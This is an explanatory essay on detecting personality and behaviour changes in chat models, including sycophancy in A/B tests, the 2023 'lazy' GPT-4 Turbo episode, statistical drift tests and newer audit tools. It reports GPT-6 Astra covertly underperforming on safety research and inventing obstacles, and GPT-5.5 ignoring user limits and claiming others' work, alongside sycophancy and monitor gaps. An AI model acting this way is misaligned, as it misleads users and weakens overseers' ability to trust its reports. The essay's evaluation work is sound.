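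A later study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), included a neutral option. Its 500 participants talked briefly with three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed the user's views, another stayed impartial and the third challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the one that affirmed their views, compared with 33.3% in an even split. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. So the preference doesn't depend on the alternative being hostile, although nearly half of the participants chose one of the other two.

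### Effects that appear after the trial ends

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that people who get a new, more flattering model use it 3% more at first, but that its bad advice drives away an extra 0.5% of them each week. After t weeks, use relative to the old model is

1.03 × 0.995ᵗ.

A two-week trial would end with use about 2% higher with the new model than with the old one, and the company would probably launch it. The advantage would disappear after about six weeks, and by week 12 use would be 3% lower than with the old model.

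Here the harm eventually shows up in the usage figures, but in other cases it might never do so. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day. Those with the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory.

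Throughout the three weeks, the same people rated their conversations with the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful and felt better after them. A company that ran the same trial but collected only those ratings would have seen favourable results the whole time.

### Harm to a few people

An average can also rise while a small number of people do much worse. Suppose 10,000 users each rate the old model 7 out of 10. The new model raises every score by 0.1, except for seven people who have a terrible experience and give it 0. The average still rises to about 7.095. Nobody would notice the difference between that and the 7.1 it would have reached without those seven ratings.

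A serious problem might realistically affect about 7 in 10,000 users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations after it released GPT-5 and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. That figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened their condition. But if a new model doubled the rate, a trial with 10,000 people per group would find, on average, about 14 cases in the new model's group and 7 in the other. Even if both models had the same rate, 21 cases would split at least that unevenly about 19% of the time.

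The example also assumes that people who are harmed give low scores. In the Claude data, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave far fewer thumbs-up when they had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs-up than average, so someone newly convinced of a conspiracy theory may rate the conversation highly.

### The hundredth compliment

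A side-by-side comparison tests one reply at a time, which is a poor way to find out what grates with repetition. Suppose a user values the first compliment at 1 point and each later one at 0.05 less than the one before. The 21st compliment is worth nothing, and those after it are annoying. After n compliments, the running total is

n − 0.025n(n − 1).

The total is 7.75 after ten compliments, but it falls to zero at the 41st and to −147.5 by the hundredth. A comparison of single replies would record only the point gained from the first compliment.

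Some evidence suggests that people come to distrust habitual praise. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of ChatGPT and found that about 1.3% described a loss of trust. These users felt that a model's feedback meant nothing if the model validated any position.

People don't always tire of flattery quickly. In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, users felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, while their other ratings of it stayed flat or declined slightly. But that chatbot had the same instructions on tone as the others, so it agreed with people without necessarily gushing. Someone who uses an assistant for work all day and is told that every question is brilliant might lose patience much sooner.

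### Why HH won its trial and then drew complaints

OpenAI said that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show sycophancy in enough detail. Any fuller explanation of why the test results and the public reaction differed is partly conjecture.

The best-supported explanation is that the A/B test repeated a bias from training. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, and these ratings were also one of the measures in its A/B tests. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated HH concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. A model trained partly to earn approval is likely to do well in a test of approval, so the good result was weaker evidence than it looked.

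The size of the audience probably mattered too. If one user in 10,000 dislikes a model enough to complain publicly, a trial with 50,000 people produces five complaints, and a release to 500 million produces 50,000. The average user could have felt the same way about HH in the trial as after the release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the immediate hostility to OpenAI's "most vocal users", who may also have different tastes from other users.

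Publicity may have added to this. People in a trial often don't know which version they have and have little reason to compare responses. After Altman announced the update, users knew something had changed, and screenshots of ridiculous responses encouraged others to try to get more ridiculous ones.

Weariness with repeated praise is a less convincing explanation on its own. Complaints started almost at once, but the trial must have lasted at least a few days to show that people returned daily. Still, heavy users could have tired of HH quickly without changing the trial's average much.

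### A possible second case: Grok 4.1

In November 2025, xAI released Grok 4.1, which it described as more perceptive and "compelling to speak with". For two weeks before the announcement, the company had quietly given early versions to a growing share of users and run blind comparisons with the existing model. Users preferred the new model 64.78% of the time, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025).

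xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) also shows more sycophancy than in Grok 4. In the test, a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, and the score is the share of cases in which the model goes along with it. Grok 4 scored 7%. Grok 4.1 scored 19% when it reasoned before answering and 23% when it didn't. The company says that it trained Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic and that this training worked, so the model might have scored even higher without it.

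The documents confirm that users preferred a model that was more sycophantic on this test, but they don't show that the two are connected. xAI had also changed Grok's style, creative writing and factual accuracy, and any of these changes could explain the preference. The test covers agreement with factual errors, so it would miss the kind of flattery HH became known for. It's also unclear whether the "previous production model" in the live comparison was Grok 4. The trial used preliminary builds, which may have differed from the final one.

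The case is still a useful warning, because the live trial alone would have given xAI no sign that its model had become more willing to endorse mistakes.

### The case for keeping A/B tests

A/B tests are a company's best evidence of how ordinary people react to a model before everyone gets it. At Meta, one such test caught a failure that the company's reward model had missed, a drop in engagement with a new version of its AI characters. Users can also recognise some kinds of harm. For example, people who regretted acting on Claude's advice gave low ratings.

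Staff have biases too. A small group that works on a model's tone every day may not notice what strikes a newcomer as cold or cloying. The Model Behavior team was right to be uneasy about HH, but it had spent years making ChatGPT sound less like what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call a prudent robot and more like a warm friend.

Some users also have good reasons to like a supportive model. Roughly 10% of the discussions in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* were positive about sycophancy or related behaviour, and one mental health professional defended ChatGPT's affirming approach. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and experts considered it safer, but some people felt they had lost a friend. A company should know about that reaction even if it decides not to change the model. But a favourable A/B test shouldn't outweigh evidence of a problem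 that the test couldn't detect.

### How companies could change the tests

The simplest proposal is to run longer trials. In the invented example above, a company would need to wait more than six weeks to see the new model fall behind. Longer trials would delay good updates and leave the trial group with a bad model for longer. One compromise would be to launch after a short trial but keep a small group on the old model for several months, so that the company could still detect slow effects by comparing the two models.

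Developers could also ask for ratings later. A user who got advice about a difficult conversation could say a week afterwards how it went. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants check in with users periodically and that developers train on long-term outcomes rather than immediate satisfaction. Their data support this for advice that people come to regret, but delayed ratings would help less when a user still believes a falsehood after a week.

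Companies could also ask users directly about flattery. Rehani and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than restrained ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a sycophantic bot would be higher than a random rating of a restrained one about 95% of the time. But the researchers built the bots to differ, and users might not notice a smaller shift between two versions of the same model.

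Measuring harm separately would address the problem of averages most directly. A company could use a classifier to count the conversations, in a sample from both groups, in which the model encouraged a delusion or endorsed a reckless plan, and block the launch if the count rose too far, regardless of the ratings. By the sample-size formula used earlier for offline tests, a trial would need about 34,000 users per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the rate from 0.07% to 0.14%. That is feasible for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Detecting a rise of a tenth, to 0.077%, would take about 2.4 million users per model.

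Cheng and colleagues doubt that companies will fix the problem unprompted, because flattery brings users back, and suggest that regulators could require behavioural audits before release. OpenAI has taken some steps voluntarily. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It added that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT has worked.

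The same post says that OpenAI still pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it considers this a sign of usefulness. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley told staff in October 2025 that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

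## The "lazy" ChatGPT of late 2023 and how outsiders test for a change

Effort is part of an assistant's personality, and a drop in effort is harder to demonstrate than flattery because one half-finished answer may be due to chance. In late 2023, many people became convinced that ChatGPT was putting less effort into its answers. OpenAI looked into the complaints and released a fix but didn't explain the cause, so outsiders had to use benchmarks and statistics to work out what had happened.

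### Complaints, a reply and a fix

Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School, wrote in November 2023 that his informal testing suggested GPT-4 might have become lazy. CIO Dive reported that he found the model could still do a task but prompted the user to do the work. According to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, other people saw ChatGPT refuse tasks after Thanksgiving (23 November). Programmers complained that it wrote incomplete code.

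Some complaints were instead about answers that were too long. Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'*, cites a Reddit user who asked for three or four sentences at most and got ten. ChatGPT also told people that it couldn't browse the internet, then seemed to change its answer after one of them typed "yes you can".

On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) replied from the ChatGPT account on X to feedback that GPT-4 was getting lazier. The company said it had not updated the model since 11 November and wrote that "this certainly isn't intentional". One user asked how a model that nobody had changed could start behaving differently.

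OpenAI's follow-up posts partly answered that question. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* reports that the company thought the model might have got worse on only some prompts, and that customers and staff could take a long time to notice this. OpenAI also mentioned that personality varies between training runs. Before each release, it compared the new model with the old one using offline evaluations and A/B tests, the same two checks that HH later passed.

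Even if the model hadn't changed since 11 November, as the reply of 8 December said, it could still have been lazier than the one people were using in October. OpenAI had introduced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4, in early November, and the name of its developer snapshot, gpt-4-1106-preview, refers to 6 November.

On 25 January 2024, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* announced a developer snapshot, gpt-4-0125-preview. The company said the model completed tasks such as writing code more thoroughly and was meant to reduce "laziness". On 4 February, Altman wrote that ChatGPT itself "should now be much less lazy". The Decoder's *OpenAI ships less lazy GPT-4 model and lowers prices for GPT-3.5* noted that OpenAI gave no details of what it had fixed.

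OpenAI gave no figures for how often GPT-4 left work unfinished before and after the November update, and it didn't say which prompts had started getting worse results. By releasing a fix, it conceded that the November model sometimes failed to finish tasks, but not that earlier versions had been better. If they had been, release testing missed a change in the model's behavior.

### Did the November model cut corners?

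The simplest explanation is that GPT-4 Turbo was lazier from the start and people took a while to notice. If one in 30 requests triggers the fault, someone who makes three requests a day will see it about once every ten days. They would need to see it several times to notice a pattern, so complaints would likely begin a few weeks after the update.

The best measurements come from aider, a tool that lets a language model edit a programmer's files. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a benchmark of 89 tasks built to provoke laziness, all based on large files from popular Python projects. In each task, the model has to turn one method (a function that belongs to a class) into a separate function outside the class. This is little more than cutting and pasting, but the model has to write out a long piece of code in full. A lazy model instead writes a comment such as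 "…include original method body…".

A script then checks four things:

1. The edited file is still valid Python.
2. The method now exists as a separate function.
3. The new function has about as many elements as the original method, which catches code that the model has replaced with a comment.
4. The original class is still there and has shrunk by about the right amount.

Aider tried two formats for the model's edits. In the older one, the model wrote a passage to search for and the text to replace it with. The new one was the unified diff, a common format in which removed lines begin with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign.

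| Model | Score with the older format | Score with unified diffs | Tasks with lazy comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 26% | 59% | Not given |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 20% | 61% | 12 with the older format, 4 with unified diffs |

The November model clearly left work undone, but laziness accounted for only some of its failures. With the older format, it failed about 71 tasks and wrote lazy comments on 12. The new format brought about 36 more passes but removed lazy comments from only eight tasks, so most of the gain must have had other causes, such as fewer edits that broke the file.

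The comparison with the June model is the one relevant to the complaints, and it is inconclusive. In the older format, the June model leads by about five tasks out of 89, which could easily be chance. The June model was also at a disadvantage, because 28% of the files were too big for it to read. It passed about 36% of the tasks it could read, while the November model passed 20% of all tasks. This gap may overstate any decline, because the files the June model couldn't read were the longest, and the November model probably did worst on those.

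The same model became much less lazy when it had to answer in unified diffs. Aider's developer suspects that this format helps because the model then writes as if for a program rather than a person, and so leaves fewer informal notes. A prompt that used popular tricks, claiming that the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000, lowered the scores with both formats. However, one person who replied to OpenAI on X said that telling ChatGPT "I have no fingers" worked.

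Outside evidence on whether the January fix worked is mixed. A post on the forum of Cursor, another coding tool, reported that the January snapshot was lazier than November's on aider's benchmark. The post, *New Benchmark shows the new gpt-4-0125-preview is lazier than the previous version*, gives no scores. Some developers found the new model much better, though still lazy at times. Aider added support for it but left its GPT-4 Turbo shortcut pointing to the November model.

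One theory at the time was that cost-cutting had made the model lazier. Shorter answers are cheaper to produce, and The Decoder mentions speculation that OpenAI had distilled GPT-4 Turbo, meaning that it had trained a cheaper model to imitate a more expensive one. Saving money is a possible motive, but that is not evidence that OpenAI acted on it. A later paper, *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025), proposes an unintended cause. If raters often mark down long-winded answers, a model may learn to keep its answers short even when a user has asked for a long one. This would be another case of a reward that is reasonable in most conversations and harmful in a few, but nobody has shown that it happened to GPT-4 Turbo.

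### The winter break hypothesis

Another theory that spread in December was that the model might have learned to do less at that time of year. People in the northern hemisphere slow down before the holidays, their writing might reflect it, and ChatGPT's system prompt included the date.

Rob Lynch, a product manager at a legal data company, tested this through the API. He gave GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task 477 times with a system prompt that set the date in May and 477 times with one that set it in December. The average answer length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, about 5% less. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in four million tries, according to a t-test, a standard comparison of two averages.

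Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, could not reproduce the result. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports his objection that the t-test was invalid because the lengths didn't follow a bell curve. Arawjo used a different test and found no significant difference.

The failed repeat is the more serious problem for Lynch. With 477 answers in each group, a t-test is usually safe even if the individual lengths aren't normally distributed, because the averages should be close to normal. But a repeat needs about 140 answers for each month to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, and a smaller one could easily miss it.

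Even if the effect was real, it was too weak to explain the complaints. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation in answer length of around 630, three times the gap between the averages. If lengths roughly followed a bell curve, a random December answer would be longer than a random May answer about 40% of the time. SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* reports that Arawjo also thought the difference was too small for users to notice. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that the difference might just be chance.

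The timing is wrong too. Mollick posted in November, before the date in the prompt reached December, and OpenAI was still working on the problem in late January.

Later research suggests a more mundane reading of Lynch's numbers. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only the date in the prompts of six open models. The questions had nothing to do with the date, and they set each model to always choose its most probable next word, so the same prompt gave the same answer every time. This table compares pairs of dates between 2024 and 2026.

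| Model | Answers that switched between right and wrong | Answers whose text changed | Average change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 2.7% | 38% | 5% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 5.9% | 69% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3% | 68% | 12% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.0% | 68% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 9.5% | 81% | 17% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 15.9% | 68% | 27% |

The length changes went in both directions, so they partly cancel out in an average. Still, a model's answers may differ between May and December for the same reason that they differ between two days in March. To show that December is special, Lynch would have needed several dates from every month, with December's answers consistently among the shortest. The study found that the month mattered most for the two Llama models, but for Llama-3.2-3B, January stood out. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, the year mattered more. GPT-4 was not among the models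 tested.

### Had users' expectations changed?

One person who replied to OpenAI asked whether users had come to expect more, or were using ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks. Both are plausible. Someone who starts with short questions and moves to long programs will get more unfinished answers even if the model stays the same.

*Quantifying Laziness* supports this indirectly. It tested later models on requests for long answers with several required parts, and in every condition they wrote less than requested or omitted a required part. If models generally skimp on long tasks, anyone who reads a viral post about lazy ChatGPT and looks for examples will find some.

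According to The Decoder, some users had already complained in the summer of 2023 that GPT-4 had got worse, when OpenAI replaced the March snapshot with the June one. OpenAI responded by keeping the March snapshot available for longer.

Changed expectations probably explain some of the complaints, perhaps including the odd ones about answers that were too long. They don't explain why the November model wrote placeholders on a test that asked for complete code. Most likely, GPT-4 Turbo did leave long tasks unfinished, and publicity then led people to blame the same fault for all sorts of bad answers. It's still unclear whether it was lazier than the previous version, because nobody has published a large enough set of answers from both to compare.

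### What the 2023 drift study measured

Chen, Zaharia and Zou had made a comparison of this kind a few months earlier. For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), they gave the same questions to the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their most widely repeated result was that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from about 97% to under 3%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in that test was prime. A model that couldn't do the arithmetic would therefore score high if it answered "yes" by default and low if it answered "no". When Chen and colleagues added numbers that weren't prime, the fall in accuracy was from 84% to 51%. The lower figure is about what a model would score by always giving the same answer.

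The coding result had a similar weakness. The study tested whether GPT-4's programs ran exactly as written, not whether they solved the problem. The share that ran fell from 52% to 10%. But the June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks, which display nicely in a chat window and stop the program from running unless someone removes them.

The critics were right that these drops were poor evidence of lost ability, but the drops were good evidence of a change in behaviour, which is what matters to some users. James Zou told CIO Dive that a change in formatting alone could break the rest of a company's software. The study's mistake is easy to repeat, because a score falls in the same way whether a model has lost ability or only changed its behaviour.

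### A test for any difference

If the question is only whether a model has changed, a tester doesn't need to grade the answers at all. The tester can compare two sets of answers directly and ask whether the same model could plausibly have written both. Statisticians call this a two-sample test, and it works like this:

1. Choose some prompts and fix everything else within reach, including the system prompt and any date in it.
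2. Collect several answers to each prompt from before and after the suspected change.
3. Choose a function k that scores how alike two answers are.
4. Compute the gap between the two sets:

 MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

5. Mix all the answers together, deal them at random into an "old" and a "new" pile, and compute the gap again. Repeat this many times. The share of random deals with a gap at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

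MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. The first two averages exclude comparisons of an answer with itself. If nothing has changed, an old answer resembles a new one about as much as it resembles another old one, and the terms roughly cancel. If the model has changed, answers resemble others from their own set more than answers from the other set, and the gap grows.

Take one coding prompt with four answers from each period. Three of the old answers are complete and one has a placeholder, while the new ones are the other way round. Let k be 1 if two answers are of the same kind and 0 if they aren't. Within each set, three of the six pairs match, so each average is 0.5. Between the sets, six of the 16 pairs match, which gives 0.375. The gap is

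0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

That drop from 75% complete to 25% is no evidence of a change. There are 70 ways to split the eight answers into two groups of four, and 34 of them give a gap at least this large in either direction, so the p-value is 0.49. With 40 answers from each period and the same percentages, the p-value would be well below one in 10,000. A user who remembers three or four bad answers has too few to show a change, as in the smaller test.

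Sorting answers into two kinds detects only the change the tester had in mind. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, uses a more general measure of similarity, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same character. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting an altered model. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that run Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published.

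Anyone can run the original version of a Llama model for comparison, but ChatGPT's weights are secret, so an outsider needs answers saved before the change. Developers can query an old snapshot while OpenAI keeps it available, but a snapshot may not behave exactly like the model in the app. When people started complaining in late November 2023, they could no longer collect answers from the October version of ChatGPT.

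A positive result also doesn't show that the new model is worse, and the cause may not be the model at all. Zahran and colleagues found that, in their median case, moving the date forward by one day switched 4.3% of answers between right and wrong, with the same weights and settings. Overall accuracy barely moves because the flips mostly cancel, but a test that compares the text with saved answers could easily raise an alarm. None of the 11 widely used evaluation tools they examined fixes the date by default. When the researchers fixed it and changed nothing else, the answers were identical to the last character.

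### Six odd days in September 2026

Someone who uses a chat app can't hold the date constant or see the full prompt. One way around this is to ask the same questions every day, so that any change can be compared with ordinary daily variation. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) did this in a study of political judgements and found a change it wasn't designed to detect.

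Each day the researchers also asked Anthropic's Claude models for their knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026. From 18 to 24 September, it gave the end of August 2026 on every day except one in the middle, when it gave January again. On 28 September it gave both answers.

Its other answers had changed on the same days. Its comments were about 16% longer, and it scored proposed reforms lower, averaging 3.41 instead of 3.67. To see whether this could be a coincidence, the researchers went through all 475,020 ways of choosing six days out of 29 and checked how often the chosen days differed from the rest by at least as much. For comment length, this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 choices.

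This is much better evidence than a collection of complaints. The researchers chose the six days by the model's answer about its cutoff, so they couldn't have picked them to make the other differences look large. The brief return to January also makes gradual drift unlikely.

A model's statement about its own cutoff is unreliable, and the study doesn't treat it as proof of identity. The study concludes that Anthropic probably served a different model or configuration under the same name. It wasn't the later Sonnet 5.5, which gave a cutoff of June 2026. A new system prompt might have had similar effects, and an outsider can't tell the two explanations apart. Anyone using the app on those days could have noticed the change only by asking the model about itself.

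### Right complaints, unchanged weights

Two episodes at Anthropic show why that distinction matters. The first was the run of serving bugs in August and September 2025. Some users suspected the company of cutting costs, as people had suspected OpenAI in 2023. In a notice quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said "we never intentionally degrade model quality as a result of demand or other factors".

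According to Anthropic's postmortem, one of the bugs sent some requests to servers configured for much longer conversations, and another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Users were right that Claude's answers had got worse, but retraining the model would not have fixed these bugs.

Faults like these are also hard to catch with a two-sample test, because most answers are still normal. If a bug affects a share ε of requests, the MMD² gap is ε² times what it would be if every request were affected. The routing bug peaked at 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, which makes ε² about 0.026. A tester would have needed roughly 40 times as many answers as for a complete switch, all collected within the hour when the bug peaked.

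The problems with Claude Code in March and April 2026 would have been hard to catch for other reasons. A test that sends single prompts in fresh conversations would have missed the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, however many answers it collected, because a fresh conversation has no earlier reasoning to delete. Developers who used the same model through the API with their own prompts wouldn't have been affected by the system prompt changes, and could have sincerely told Claude Code's users that they were imagining things.

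### A matched comparison at OpenAI

Companies can run cleaner comparisons than outsiders, but they still need a reason to run them. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, describes a kind of laziness that depended on the purpose of the work. OpenAI staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles while helping with some safety research. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the task was framed as research to make models more capable, and about 10% when it was framed as safety research, without disclosing that it was doing less.

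## Tests added since 2025 and what they have caught

In May 2025, OpenAI promised that a personality problem alone could stop a model's launch. Keeping that promise requires tests that reveal such problems before release. Some of the newer tests score a trait chosen in advance, such as sycophancy. Others look for any difference between the old and new models.

### Scores for sycophancy

OpenAI published sycophancy scores in the GPT-5 system card, the report on testing it released with the model in August 2025. A grader scored how sycophantic the models' answers were in conversations that resembled real use. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main chat model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In an early measurement on real traffic, the chat model was sycophantic 69% less often than the latest GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

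OpenAI had also used scores of this kind as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5, so the good results are weaker evidence than they look, as HH's A/B test results were. If the grader misses a subtle kind of flattery, training won't discourage it and it won't show up in the test scores.

These scores are hard to follow through later versions. Neither the GPT-5.1 card nor the GPT-5.5 Instant card has a section on sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has long chapters on health and alignment, but none of their headings mentions sycophancy. OpenAI may still run the test without publishing the results.

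### Scores for emotional reliance

The cards do report a related trait, emotional reliance, which means unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a test for it, which the company then added to its standard safety review before each release.

In the original version, the model writes the next reply in a difficult conversation, typically a very long one whose earlier turns contain bad answers from past models. A grader model then judges whether the reply breaks OpenAI's policy. In a later version, a second model plays the user and reacts to the tested model's replies, all of which the grader checks. Tang and colleagues found that simulated users that adapt in this way expose failures that fixed scripts miss.

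The table shows the share of replies that broke the policy, which is 100% minus the published score.

| Model | Fixed test, October 2025 card | Fixed test, November 2025 card | Simulated users, May 2026 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, 15 August version | 49.3% | 31.2% | – |
| GPT-5 Instant, 3 October version | 2.4% | 1.4% | – |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | – | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | – | – | 0.8% |
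| GPT-5.3 Instant | – | – | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | – | – | 3.7% |

Only figures in the same column are comparable. The August model's failure rate differs by 18 percentage points between two cards published 16 days apart. OpenAI had warned that its new tests might change.

OpenAI meant GPT-5.1 Instant to be more conversational, and it failed about four times as often as the model it replaced. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (OpenAI, 2025) calls this a slight regression. The A/B test also showed a decline, but with low statistical confidence because bad replies are very rare in ordinary use and few users took part. OpenAI launched the model, noted that it still did better than the August version, and said it was investigating.

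Similarly, GPT-5.5 Instant had a failure rate of 3.7%, compared with 0.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), this increase was not statistically significant, and online trials showed no rise in bad replies. But an increase of that size would normally be significant with more than about 200 independent replies per model. The test therefore probably had fewer replies, or took many from the same few conversations, which provides less evidence. Such a test can miss a severalfold increase in a rare behaviour.

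So a worse score on these tests does not automatically block a launch. OpenAI runs them as part of its safety review, but neither card gives a passing score.

The tests are also narrow. The blogger Mowshowitz points out in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's mental health measures only check whether the model violated a policy. A model could become noticeably clingier or much colder and still get a perfect score.

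### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI tests new models by replaying conversations people have already had, so it has to guess less about what people will ask. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details, deleted the last answer in each and had GPT-5.5 write a new one. It then used software to label the new answers and estimate how common each problem would be after release.

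Replaying turns from ordinary use shows how often a problem occurs there, which deliberately difficult prompts can't do. OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns, or about one in 1,800, might violate its harassment policy before other safeguards took effect. At that rate, a company would have to replay around 180,000 turns to find 100 cases.

OpenAI can check the method by replaying GPT-5.4's conversations through GPT-5.4. The new answers should contain problems at the same rate as the originals. The rates sometimes differ, and the company acknowledges significant biases in its estimates. In earlier research, OpenAI could still predict whether a problem was about to become much more common.

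Replay probably understates a change in personality, because the earlier turns contain the old model's answers and language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text. The test also stops after one new answer, so it can't show whether the new model would talk someone into a bad idea over several turns.

Even so, replay revealed a change in how GPT-5.5 treats people. OpenAI replayed coding sessions by its own staff and simulated the tools the model would have used. The simulation was good enough that a model asked to pick out the real session chose correctly only 52.5% of the time. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4 Thinking, though almost always in minor ways. It more often:

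- treated existing work as its own
- ignored limits that the user had set on changes to the code
- took action when the user had only asked a question.

OpenAI also tested whether its monitor could recognise a kind of misbehaviour not described in its instructions. Staff removed the description of each category and ran the monitor again. On a scale from 0 to 4, it still gave 95% of the level 3 cases at least a 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. People mainly review cases rated 3 or 4, so the monitor would often flag a new problem but rate it too low for review. OpenAI is building extra stages to address this.

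The published categories covered disallowed content, deception and misbehaviour by coding agents. The same method would work with a classifier for flattery.

### Auditors that hold whole conversations

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for automated audits, in October 2025. It uses one model to investigate another:

1. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as to find out whether the model encourages a user who is losing touch with reality.
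2. An auditor model plays the user for many turns. It can invent the results of tools the tested model tries to use, or go back and try a different message.
3. A judge model reads the conversation and scores it for sycophancy, encouragement of delusions and other behaviour.

In a first trial, Anthropic ran 111 such instructions on 14 models. The judge scored every conversation on the same 36 measures, so an audit designed to find deception can also turn up flattery.

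The auditor has a different conversation each time, so a new model may look more sycophantic than the old one only because the auditor pushed it harder. Companies can reduce this problem by running each instruction many times, but they can't do much about a model that behaves better when it detects that it is talking to an auditor.

Models used as judges also have biases. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, re-tested 50 widely cited findings on newer models and found that judges' preference for their own output was one of the few effects that had grown stronger. A company that uses its latest model to judge itself should compare the verdicts with those of an outside model or of people.

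### Finding differences that nobody has named

All of these methods depend partly on a list of problems. A company can also put the old and new models' answers side by side and ask what has changed.

The simplest way is to count words. OpenAI did this after GPT-5.1's launch, but its check included "goblin" only because a researcher had noticed the word. A count of the whole vocabulary would not need such luck, though it would need a lot of text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a word appears in 20 of the old model's 100,000 answers and in 55 of the new model's, a rise of 175%. The difference in standard errors is roughly

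z = (55 − 20) / √(55 + 20) ≈ 4.0.

That difference would be very strong evidence if the company checked only one word. But if it checks 50,000 words, about three will differ that much by chance, and "goblin" would appear on a short list of mostly chance results. With twice as many answers and the same rates, z rises to 5.7, which would almost never happen by chance, even among 50,000 words.

Word counts work well for verbal tics and badly for attitudes. A model can endorse a reckless plan in perfectly ordinary words.

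A language model can also describe the differences. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap et al., 2024) gave a model pairs of answers to the same prompts and asked how the two sources differed. Other models then rated more pairs on each proposed difference, and the researchers kept only the differences that the raters agreed on and that distinguished the sources. The method described Llama-3-70B as friendlier and funnier than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Using such descriptions, it correctly identified which model wrote an answer 80% of the time and predicted people's preferences 61% of the time.

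Applied to HH, this method might have produced the description "praises the user more" even if no one had suspected flattery. It could also have missed a rare difference, because the describing model reads only a sample of the pairs. Someone still has to decide whether each difference matters, since not all of them are faults.

A company with access to both models' weights can also compare the models' internal activity. A crosscoder does this by learning a single set of features that can reconstruct both models' activity on the same text. Features that matter to only one model may reflect what training changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared a small Google model before and after its chat training and found new features for things like false information and personal questions. They also found that the usual way of training crosscoders makes some shared features look new.

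### Persona vectors

Persona vectors also use a model's internal activity, but they track a trait someone has chosen. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) developed them in *Persona Vectors*, with sycophancy, malice and making up facts as their main examples.

While a model writes, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers look for the direction in which that point moves when the model becomes more sycophantic:

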